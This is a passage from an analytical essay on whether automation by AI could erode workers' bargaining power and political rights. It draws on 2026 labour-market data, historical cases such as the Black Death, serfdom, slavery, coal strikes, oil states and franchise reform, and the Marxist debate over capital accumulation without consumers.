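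Human-intrinsic work gives workers narrower leverage. Musicians who refuse to play can disappoint an audience but cannot stop the machines that produce everything else. A musicians' union might raise ticket prices, though it would have little to threaten a government with beyond its members' votes.

Owners' income rises from two thirds of workers' income to about 1.2 times workers' income. If money buys political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, workers whose incomes stay the same would have less influence than before. The Anthropic model cannot be used to test this because it leaves out politics.

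### What the labour market showed in 2026

The official labour share was at a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Earlier figures are not strictly comparable with this one, because the government revised its national accounts back to 2021 before publishing it. Fortune (2026) had reported 53.8 percent for the same quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had given 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, so the small rise since then may not be a real recovery. A report on the second-quarter figures by the news site GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the share's long decline, and both began long before generative AI.

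The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the group where a model could do the most. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

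Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid.

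Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the difference between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero statistically. Education could be a rival explanation, or AI could be affecting graduates more because it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. Some of the differences between occupations also appeared before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

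Later data from the same project are similar. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed. The dashboard also shows that among home health aides, whose work AI hardly touches, the youngest workers are now gaining jobs faster than any other age group.

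In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, Lichtenberg reports. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI, than among other workers. McCrory attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. There was no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and people who knew their field got better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

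His employer has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but he contradicted its chief executive, who had warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. A review from Brookings, an American research institute, also describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims that AI has harmed particular groups of workers as premature.

### How all of these can be true

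The Canaries gap is small relative to the whole economy, although it is large for the young workers affected. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022, so this group is under 6 percent of all employees. A 19 percent shortfall in that group comes to about 1 percent of total employment, even before subtracting young people who found other work.

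Unemployment figures can miss such people. Official surveys classify unemployed workers by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. If the graduate takes a job in a shop or goes back to university, unemployment does not rise. McCrory's comparison between exposed and unexposed workers could therefore show no change even as it becomes harder to enter the exposed occupations.

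The labour share can fall without any loss of jobs. Profits per unit of output at American corporations outside finance rose by 17.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while hours worked at those companies also rose. AI could have contributed to the rise in profits, but so could anything else that lets firms raise prices faster than wages.

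None of this settles where AI is heading. Korinek and colleagues point out that a quiet labour market fits both their modest scenario and the early stage of their extreme one, because the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

### Signs that leverage is falling

If workers lose power before they lose jobs, the loss should appear in pay before it appears in employment figures. In the earlier bargaining example, a cheaper machine cut the worker's wage even though the firm never bought it. The Anthropic model produces a similar result for a whole group of occupations. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage ended 42 percent lower than without AI. Cognitive employment fell by only 1.3 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers was 2.6 percent, slightly below normal.

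Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, but they change what they offer new recruits much more freely, so starting salaries in exposed occupations should be an early sign. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on these salaries as mixed. The Canaries study finds that base pay has not adjusted so far, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

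How often people quit their jobs is another sign, because it reflects their bargaining power. Between 2001 and 2019, a 10 percent fall in Americans' chance of finding a job went with a fall of about 5 percent in the rate at which they quit. The Canaries study reports that both hiring and departures have declined since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. Because hiring has also declined, the drop in departures more likely means that workers have fewer places to go than that their jobs are secure. AI is probably not the main cause, since the same thing has happened in the least exposed occupations.

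People may also stop looking for work, in which case they do not count as unemployed. The website *AI, work and the next downturn* (AI, Work and the Economy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell by 0.6 percentage points in June 2026, after more than two years of little change. A one-month drop could easily reverse.

If workers were losing bargaining power, one would expect their pay to grow more slowly than their output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 percent. That gap is consistent with a loss of bargaining power, but one year is weak evidence, and the figures do not show that AI is the cause. The evidence would be stronger if pay lagged furthest behind output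 in the occupations where AI does the most work, while employment there held steady. A more direct test would be how much a firm can still produce when its staff walk out.

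## Did being needed win people rights? The historical evidence

Labour markets have changed too little to show what happens to people when employers need them less. Larger changes happened in the past, when plagues made workers scarce, a new fuel took fewer people to produce, and governments found sources of income other than their own people. Kulveit and colleagues base part of their case on this history. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states built schools and extended political rights because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If they are right, people should have gained when rulers and employers needed them more, and lost when they were needed less. Some of the best evidence concerns feudal lords, who were not capitalists but depended just as heavily on other people's work.

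### The Black Death in England

Plague killed around half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. With further outbreaks, the population fell from about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s to about 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. There was as much land as before, so employers needed each surviving worker far more, and the government tried at once to stop workers from profiting. Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, describes the Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351. These laws fixed wages at pre-plague levels and favoured yearly contracts over day work. They also required able-bodied people without work to take it, and barred workers from leaving home if there was work there. Offenders faced fines, the stocks or prison.

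The laws had some success in the early 1350s, when local communities could set part of the fines against their own taxes, but they failed after that. Money wages rose by over half between the early 1340s and the early 1370s. Bailey thinks the laws failed partly because many employers did not want to enforce the statute, which relied on unpaid local jurors to report offenders. He searched the court records of eight manors, most of them held by powerful landlords who had the means and motive to use it. Seven brought no prosecutions under the statute between 1350 and 1400. The eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, prosecuted 13 people for leaving during the harvest, 11 of them in one case. Eight manors are a small sample, and royal justices were more active for a time. In 1352 they took more than £84 in fines from Colchester alone.

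Each lord gained if the other lords kept to the old wage, but lost if his own fields lay unploughed. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022), a survey of research on the plague, describes how this weakened the lords' ability to act together. Serfdom declined too. In 1300 about half of the English were serfs, who owed their lord labour or fees and could not leave without his permission. The number of serfs fell from about 2 million to 1 million by 1400, and to a few thousand by 1500. Bailey's study of 28 manors suggests that most serfs escaped by moving away. Formal grants of freedom and open resistance mattered less, and the king's government crushed the largest rising, the Peasants' Revolt of 1381.

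Workers' gains after the plague came more slowly than the term "golden age" of labour suggests. *Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2023) studies farm workers whom lords hired for up to a year at a time between 1270 and 1440. The lords' need for these workers jumped in 1348, but their pay hardly moved for decades. They received most of it in grain, which protected them when bread was expensive but tied them to the lord, because grain is hard to carry and save. They won higher pay, and took more of it in cash, only late in the fourteenth century, when other jobs and vacant land were easier to find and grain was cheaper. The historian John Hatcher also doubts that ordinary labourers could find work for 250 days a year at the daily rates in the published figures.

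So labor scarcity helped English workers, but mainly once they could find work elsewhere. In the earlier bargaining example, the plague raised the maximum an employer would pay, but the worker's pay rose reliably only when their other offers also improved.

### Serfdom in eastern Europe

Peasants east of the river Elbe had been among the freest in Europe, but most became serfs between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) argued that scarce labour gives landowners a reason to use force. For example, if a family can grow 100 bushels a year on free land, a landowner has to offer them 100 bushels to work for him, which leaves him nothing. If the state forbids peasants to leave, he can take 40 bushels and leave the family 60. Once the country fills up and another family's work adds only 60 bushels, he can hire free workers for 60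 and no longer needs force. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three.

Domar based this on Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little without people to farm it. Peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga, and large landowners lured away others with privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the state to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did. Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. The state's need for soldiers therefore helped the soldiers at the peasants' expense. Jedwab and colleagues summarise a similar argument by the political scientist Margaret Peters, that rulers who relied on nobles to fight for them allowed serfdom, while rulers with tax-funded armies could refuse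 it.

Domar admitted that his model could not predict whether labour scarcity would free peasants or enslave them, because that depended on what governments did. He had no good economic explanation for England after 1348. The Marxist historian Robert Brenner put this problem at the centre of a long debate with *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976). He pointed out that population fell in both eastern and western Europe, yet serfdom collapsed in the west and grew in the east. In Catalonia, too, lords tightened their control after the plague, until peasants took up arms and won a royal settlement in 1486 that let them buy their freedom. Brenner argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome. He thought western German villages had built up strong organisations and villages east of the Elbe had not. Heide Wunder replied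 in *Peasant Organization and Class Conflict in Eastern and Western Germany* (1978) that eastern villages had working communal institutions too.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the Black Death may not have struck the east as hard. Izdebski and colleagues (2022) studied ancient pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands across Europe and found that farming continued to expand in parts of Poland and the Baltic through the plague years. Later plagues give a cleaner test. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected data on the labour obligations of serfs in Estonia, where the plague of 1710 to 1712 cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Manors lost anywhere from none to all of their people, and within a county the deaths were unrelated to soil, roads, farming or earlier labour demands.

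Raster compared 460 manors as they were in 1732. On average, lords demanded 27.5 days of work a week per haken, a unit of about six hectares. A typical household farmed a quarter to a half of a haken. Where the population had fallen by one standard deviation more, lords demanded about 2.2 more days per haken, or roughly half a day to a day more per household. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the losses caused by the plague, the estimate rose to about 5.3 days per haken, though with a wide margin of error. Two earlier plagues had much smaller effects in the same direction.

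Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, found a similar pattern in 11,670 Bohemian villages in 1757. In most of them, 10 percent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 percent more forced labour by people alone, and 5 to 10 percent more by people working with animals. But after the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily released serfs in the emptiest villages from forced labour, because the serfs needed nearly all their time to stay alive.

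The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain both outcomes with one model. When workers are scarce, each one's labour is more valuable, which gives a lord more reason to use force. But workers could also earn more by running away, which makes force less effective. Which effect is stronger depends on whether workers have anywhere to go. In Estonia, the German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and returned runaways to one another. In Bohemia, the towns restricted rural crafts, and being near a town did not reduce forced labour. After Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, peasants could legally move, and those who moved went to manors that demanded on average 2.28 fewer days of labour per haken each week.

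### Slavery

The American South depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people. The country had plenty of fertile land and too few people to farm it, and Domar thought the case fitted his hypothesis with "embarrassing simplicity". The scarcity of enslaved people's labour raised the price owners paid each other for them, and they received none of that money.

Domar showed why an owner might keep slaves even if free people work better, which is sometimes given as the reason slavery was bound to disappear. Suppose a free worker produces 120 a year and costs 70 in wages, while a slave produces 100 and costs 30 to keep. The country would gain 20 if the owner freed the slave, but the owner makes 70 from the slave and would make only 50 from the free worker. If better tools double what both can produce, and the free wage doubles too but the slave's keep stays at 30, the owner makes 170 from the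 slave and 100 from the free worker, so the owner's advantage from slavery grows from 20 to 70.

Enslaved Americans gained their freedom in the Civil War. About half a million of them reached the Union army's lines, which W. E. B. Du Bois described in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) as a general strike, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union. Constitutional amendments ended slavery in 1865 and gave Black men the vote in 1870. Need played a part, since the Union needed soldiers and the South could not replace the workers who left. But planters had needed enslaved workers for two centuries, and most of those workers had no safe place to escape to until the Union army came.

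Black southerners' loss of the vote after Reconstruction is strong evidence that being needed does not protect people's rights. Federal troops stopped protecting southern Black voters in 1877, and southern states later introduced literacy tests, property tests and poll taxes. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according to C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955). Planters still needed Black workers to grow sugar and cotton, but those workers lost the vote because nobody with enough power would defend it.

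### Whether need keeps people alive

Wright's comparison of settlers in South Africa and North America suggested that being needed might at least protect people from extermination. The Black Death provides better evidence. Across Europe, people blamed Jews for the plague and destroyed or expelled about half of at least 363 urban Jewish communities. Jedwab and colleagues describe their earlier study of 124 cities for which they knew both the death rate and whether Jews lived there.

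Cities that lost more people to the plague were less likely to attack their Jewish residents. The proposed explanation is that a city short of people had more use for merchants, doctors and lenders. The protection was 50% stronger where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where other moneylenders were nearby. This last result resembles what the writers on AI fear, because the people were no less skilled and only the supply of substitutes differed. The protection was also weaker near places where people had earlier accused Jews of ritual murder, so hatred could outweigh economic interest. Cities that attacked their Jewish communities grew more slowly for centuries afterwards.

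The history of slavery is a rougher comparison, but it fits Cairnes's remark, which Marx quoted, that owners spare slaves when they cannot easily buy others. British planters in the Caribbean could buy new captives until 1807. Ships landed more than two million Africans in those colonies, but only about two thirds of a million enslaved people were living there when slavery ended in 1834. The United States banned slave imports from 1808, and its enslaved population grew from 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The supply of captives explains only part of the difference, because sugar was deadlier work than cotton and the Caribbean had more tropical disease.

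### Coal and oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell gives much of the credit for the spread of the vote and the first welfare programmes in Europe to workers' power to stop a whole country by cutting off its coal. He argues that industrial cities around 1900 depended on coal from a few districts, which reached them along a few railway lines and canals. Large crews cut the coal underground, where managers could not easily watch them, and other crews loaded it, hauled it and shovelled it into furnaces. A strike at any of these points could halt factories, trains and power stations. American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries between 1881 and 1905.

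Mitchell argues that oil weakened that power. Oil takes fewer people to produce, and they work above ground. Pumps and pipelines move it without crews of loaders, and a tanker can change course if one port is on strike. He claims that American officials used aid to western Europe after the Second World War to promote oil, partly to weaken the coal unions.

Mitchell's miners were needed, held a strategic position and had strong unions, so their successes cannot show which of these mattered most. Historians of coal elsewhere doubt that it favoured democracy. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2021) follows the huge Fushun colliery in Manchuria, which supplied first the Japanese empire and then Communist China. Both states depended on coal, and both ran the mine with little regard for the miners' wishes. *Powering Empire* (2020), by On Barak, shows how British coal supported imperial rule in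 the Middle East. Nazi Germany relied heavily on the miners of the Ruhr, but it abolished their unions in 1933 and later sent large numbers of forced labourers into the pits.

The timing also fits part of the argument poorly. British miners lost their 1926 dispute while coal was still the country's main fuel. The government had built up stocks and imported more, and after seven months most miners went back to longer hours and lower pay. Oil workers have had leverage too. In late 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers stopped the country's oil exports and helped bring down the shah, though the government that followed was not a democracy.

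Britain's later coal strikes fit Mitchell's argument better. Miners won large pay rises in 1972 and 1974. Before the strike of 1984 and 1985, the government stockpiled coal. During the strike, power stations burned far more oil and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the strike failed after a year. The country still used a great deal of coal, but it could now manage without most of the strikers for long enough to defeat them. Mitchell does not measure how much coal contributed to democracy, and the evidence supports the narrower claim that workers who are free to organise have power when they can cut off something that has no ready substitute.

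### Governments that live on oil

A government that sells oil also depends less on its people's work, because it can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing that work. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than otherwise expected. Ross suggested three reasons: such governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, they can afford more police and soldiers, and oil wealth does less than other growth to move people into the kinds of education and work that lead them to demand a say.

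Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others for reasons that predate their oil production. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800, to test whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Countries generally did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

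Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They argued that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to differ between periods, they found that it made a move to democracy less likely after about 1980. Both results can be correct, because the theory concerns oil money that reaches the government, and much of the money did not reach it for most of the long period in Haber and Menaldo's data. But this leaves only a few decades of evidence from a limited number of oil states, many in one region.

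Norway shows that a country can grow rich from oil without its people losing their rights. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service decades before it discovered its first large oilfield in 1969. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. It still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so its experience cannot show how a democracy fares when it no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes.

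Dictatorships with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear being overthrown, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. On this account, Omanis benefited because they could threaten the government, even though it had little need of their taxes.

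The small Gulf states are also evidence against the idea that being needed wins people rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up around nine in ten workers. These economies could not run without them, yet they cannot vote, have few political rights, and in most cases can stay only while they have a job. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive public jobs, cheap housing and free services. Rulers can deport foreigners, but they have reason to keep citizens content, even though citizens have little voting power either.

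### The vote and the fear of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolutions. The article explains why the rich would give away power when they could offer money. Suppose poor people look ten years ahead. A revolution would bring them 10 a year but cause losses worth 60 in lives and damage, for a net gain of 40. The rich can offer 20 this year, but the poor will not trust a promise of more next year, because the threat of revolution will have passed by then. A vote that brings benefits of 5 a year is worth 50 over the ten years and is much harder to take back, so the poor accept it instead of revolting.

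In this theory, people must be able to threaten the elite to win rights, whether or not the elite needs their work. England's Swing riots offer a test of this theory. In the winter of 1830–31, farm labourers in the south and east burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines, which were taking away their main winter work. *Rage against the Machines* (Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2020) used farm advertisements in newspapers to trace where the machines had spread, and found that parishes with threshing machines were much more likely to riot.

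In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the number of riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the seats that supporters of parliamentary reform won in the 1831 election. Reformers did better where there had been more riots nearby, after adjusting for other differences between constituencies. The voters, about 344,000 people, were mostly better off than the rioters, and seeing the violence at first hand seems to have convinced some of them that reform was safer. The contest over reform was close, and the first version of the reform bill had passed its second reading in the Commons that March by a single vote.

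The rioters gained much less. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to middle-class householders, but most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. So people whose work was losing its value could still frighten the elite into sharing power, though with other people. Reform has other explanations too. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the elite wanted a wider vote because politicians would then spend money on clean water and sanitation instead of favours for a few supporters.

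### Mass armies

The best support for the claim that need brings benefits comes from war. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2016), in *Taxing the Rich*, studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. Before the First World War, top income tax rates were low almost everywhere. Countries that then put at least 2 percent of their population into uniform raised these rates far more than countries that stayed out. The top American rate went from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think the main reason was the argument that if the state could conscript poor men to fight, it was fair to tax rich men more. The cost of war would have pushed taxes up in any case, but governments could have raised the money from everyone. Extending the vote did not by itself lead to much higher taxes on the rich.

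The connection between military service and the vote is looser. Britain's Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, raising the electorate from under 8 million to over 21 million. Supporters argued that men who had fought could hardly be refused the vote. But many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30 and could not vote until 1928, and French women, who did similar work, could not vote until after 1944. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, but its electoral system gave the rich far more weight until the revolution of 1918. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War, but most of those from the South returned to states where they could not vote.

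The need for mass armies has since declined. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Top tax rates fell in many countries in the late twentieth century, as the theory predicts, although trade and changing ideas about taxes may also explain this. Nobody lost the vote when conscription ended. People who already had political rights could use them to protect those rights, at least while the state still depended on their work and taxes.

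### Separating need from power

In most of these cases, people became more needed and more powerful at the same time, as did miners with strong unions and soldiers who came home in 1918 to a continent in revolution. The most informative cases are those in which people became more needed without gaining power, or gained power without becoming more needed.

| Group | How much others needed them | What else they could do | What happened |
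|---|---|---|---|
| English serfs after 1348 | Much more than before | Leave for another lord or a town | Serfdom died out |
| Estonian serfs after 1712 | Much more than before | Very little, since lords returned runaways | Lords demanded more work |
| Black workers in Louisiana, 1896 to 1904 | About as much as before | Little, without federal protection | Almost all lost the vote |
| English farm labourers in 1830 | Less than before | Riot | Others gained the vote, and they did not |
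| Omanis in the 1970s | Little, as taxpayers | Some were in armed rebellion | Public services grew quickly |

The first three rows are strong evidence against the claim that people gained rights simply because they were needed. An owner who needs workers will take their work by force if they have no way to leave or resist. But being needed did increase what workers could win by leaving, striking or fighting. English serfs could make gains without organising, as long as lords competed for them.

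The last two rows suggest that people can win something through the threat of revolt even when their work is worth little. This evidence is weaker, because the English labourers won little for themselves and Oman's rulers may have had other reasons to build hospitals, including a new sultan's own wishes. Both governments also needed other people to suppress revolt. England's used soldiers and mounted volunteers to put down the riots, and Oman's relied on British officers and foreign troops as well as its own.

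The history of Norway and of the countries that ended conscription gives some reason to hope that people can keep their rights after one particular need for them ends. But no society has yet managed without human work, so none of this evidence can show whether rights would survive that. When machines or foreigners replaced a group in the past, its members could often look for other work, and the people who still had work could vote, strike or fight on their behalf. Even the ruler of Equatorial Guinea needs guards and oil workers. Full automation would remove the need for everyone's work, including the guards', at about the same time.

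## Can capital grow without human customers?

Machines that did all the work would not buy the bread and shirts they made. Many people conclude that owners could never do without everyone else, because people who earn nothing cannot buy anything. *When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) gives the usual example of Henry Ford, who understood that his assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. If this is right, people would keep some hold over capital even after their work lost its value, because owners would still need them as customers. Marxists debated a version of this claim more than a century ago, using Marx's scheme of who buys what.

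### Marx's two departments

Marx's *Capital Volume II*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's notes in 1885, divides production into two departments. Department I makes producer goods, such as coal and machines. Department II makes consumer goods, such as bread and shirts. Marx assigns each department a figure for its yearly output, which could be in millions of pounds. As before, c is the value of the materials and equipment used up, v is wages and s is surplus value.

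| | c | v | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department I (producer goods) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Department II (consumer goods) | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |

Marx first supposes that the owners spend all their surplus value on themselves, so the economy does not grow. The workers and owners of Department II buy 1,000 of their own department's consumer goods. Firms in Department I buy 4,000 of one another's producer goods to replace what they have used up. The firms in Department II need the remaining 2,000 of producer goods, and the workers and owners of Department I want the remaining 2,000 of consumer goods, so the two departments trade.

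The trade balances only if the wages and surplus value of Department I equal the constant capital of Department II, or v1 + s1 = c2. Here 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. If the owners in Department I spent only 800 of their 1,000, Department II would have 200 of unsold consumer goods and be 200 short of the money to replace its machines.

Workers buy only a sixth of what firms sell in this scheme, because wages total 1,500 and sales total 9,000. Owners buy another 1,500, and firms buy the remaining 6,000 from one another. But those 6,000 only replace what firms used up during the year. That leaves 3,000, all of it consumer goods.

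In a growing economy, owners invest part of the surplus instead of consuming it. Nikolai Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925) gives the balance condition for this case. The workers and owners of Department I, including newly hired workers, must spend as much on consumer goods as the firms of Department II spend on producer goods, including equipment for expansion.

### Tugan-Baranovsky's last worker

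*Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) describes Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky as arguably the first Russian economist with an international reputation. He pointed out that a firm's order for machinery is demand just as much as a family's order for bread, so he concluded that total demand can rise while people consume less, as long as industries grow in the right proportions to one another.

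An example that starts from Marx's figures shows how this could work. Wages fall by 500 a year as owners replace workers with machines, while the owners keep spending 1,500 on themselves.

| Year | Producer goods sold | Consumer goods sold to workers | Consumer goods sold to owners | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

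In the second year, firms use up the 6,000 of producer goods from the year before and make goods worth 9,500. After replacing the producer goods and paying wages of 1,000, the owners have 2,500 left. They consume 1,500 and spend the other 1,000 on extra machines, so nothing goes unsold. By the third year, people consume a third less than at the start, and total sales are 11 percent higher. Paul Sweezy points out in *The Theory of Capitalist Development* (1970) that some workers and equipment have to move from making consumer goods to making producer goods.

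Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit in a passage that Sweezy quotes, where he imagined machines replacing every worker except one. That worker runs all the machinery to make new machines, along with consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists want to consume less, the economy makes more iron and coal, which are used to produce still more iron and coal, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like "the greatest nonsense". He used the case only to show that his theory held even there, and did not expect the number of workers to shrink like this.

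The American economist John Bates Clark had described something similar in 1898. He wrote that if capitalists saved all their income above a fixed amount, they would build "more mills that should make more mills for ever". He agreed that this would leave no unsold goods, but called the case unreal.

### The replies

Sweezy found that Marxist writers unanimously rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's theory. Karl Kautsky, then the leading authority on Marxism, answered that "Production is and remains production for human consumption." He suggested that Tugan-Baranovsky might think otherwise because hundreds of firms helped to make a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and trucks that carried the cotton to port. In an old industrial country that exported rails, people could easily forget that the rails ultimately served to produce consumer goods such as shirts.

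Bukharin built his reply on these chains of production. A foundry with better equipment supplies more looms, and the looms produce more cloth. If people cannot afford the cloth, there will soon be too many looms as well, and then too much iron. This is a good argument about looms, because nobody orders one without expecting to sell cloth. But it does not rule out the coal and iron example, since a furnace can make iron for more furnaces without adding to the supply of cloth. Bukharin mostly ridiculed that case, writing that the last worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. But even if the work were pointless, people could still do it for profit.

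Bukharin also argued that new machines burn more fuel, so the mines have to hire more workers, who then buy more consumer goods. The argument was reasonable in 1925, but it would fail under full automation because machines would also do the mining.

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg argued that capitalism needed buyers outside the system, such as peasants and colonies. She reasoned that workers can buy only what their wages cover, that capitalists do not expand production in order to feed them, and that capitalists cannot invest what they consume themselves. Making machines to make more machines was, in her words, an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that capitalism would run out of outside buyers.

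She also tried to show that technical progress would upset the balance in Marx's scheme. In her example, firms use more machinery per worker each year, and the ratio of constant to variable capital rises from 5 to 1 in the first year to 8 to 1 in the fourth. Producer goods then fall short by 16 in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, while the same amounts of consumer goods go unsold. This result assumes that owners invest their surplus only in their own department. If clothing manufacturers could put their money into foundries, both the shortage and the glut would shrink.

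Bukharin thought it was a mistake even to ask whom production is for. He compared it to asking whose interests a falling rate of profit serves, when no capitalist wants one. An economy can likewise grow in a way that serves nobody's interests.

None of these replies refutes Tugan-Baranovsky on logical grounds, because his figures add up and the critics found no contradiction in them. But the figures prove less than he thought. Sweezy observes that the scheme's balance condition comes from assuming that supply equals demand, so it is no surprise that they turn out equal. Luxemburg made the same complaint more harshly, saying that this kind of accumulation could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted.

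The serious objection concerns what investors would do. In *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, Bellofiore (2022) reads Luxemburg as writing about too little investment, although most readers have thought her subject was too little consumption. On Bellofiore's reading, she is asking why anyone would keep ordering machines if the only customers are other people ordering machines.

### Why investors might stop

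The Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave the clearest answer in a 1967 essay on the dispute, reprinted in his *Selected Essays* (1971). He thought Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what could happen with what does happen, and that Luxemburg had wrongly imagined capitalists deciding together whether there was a market for more goods, when each firm decides for itself.

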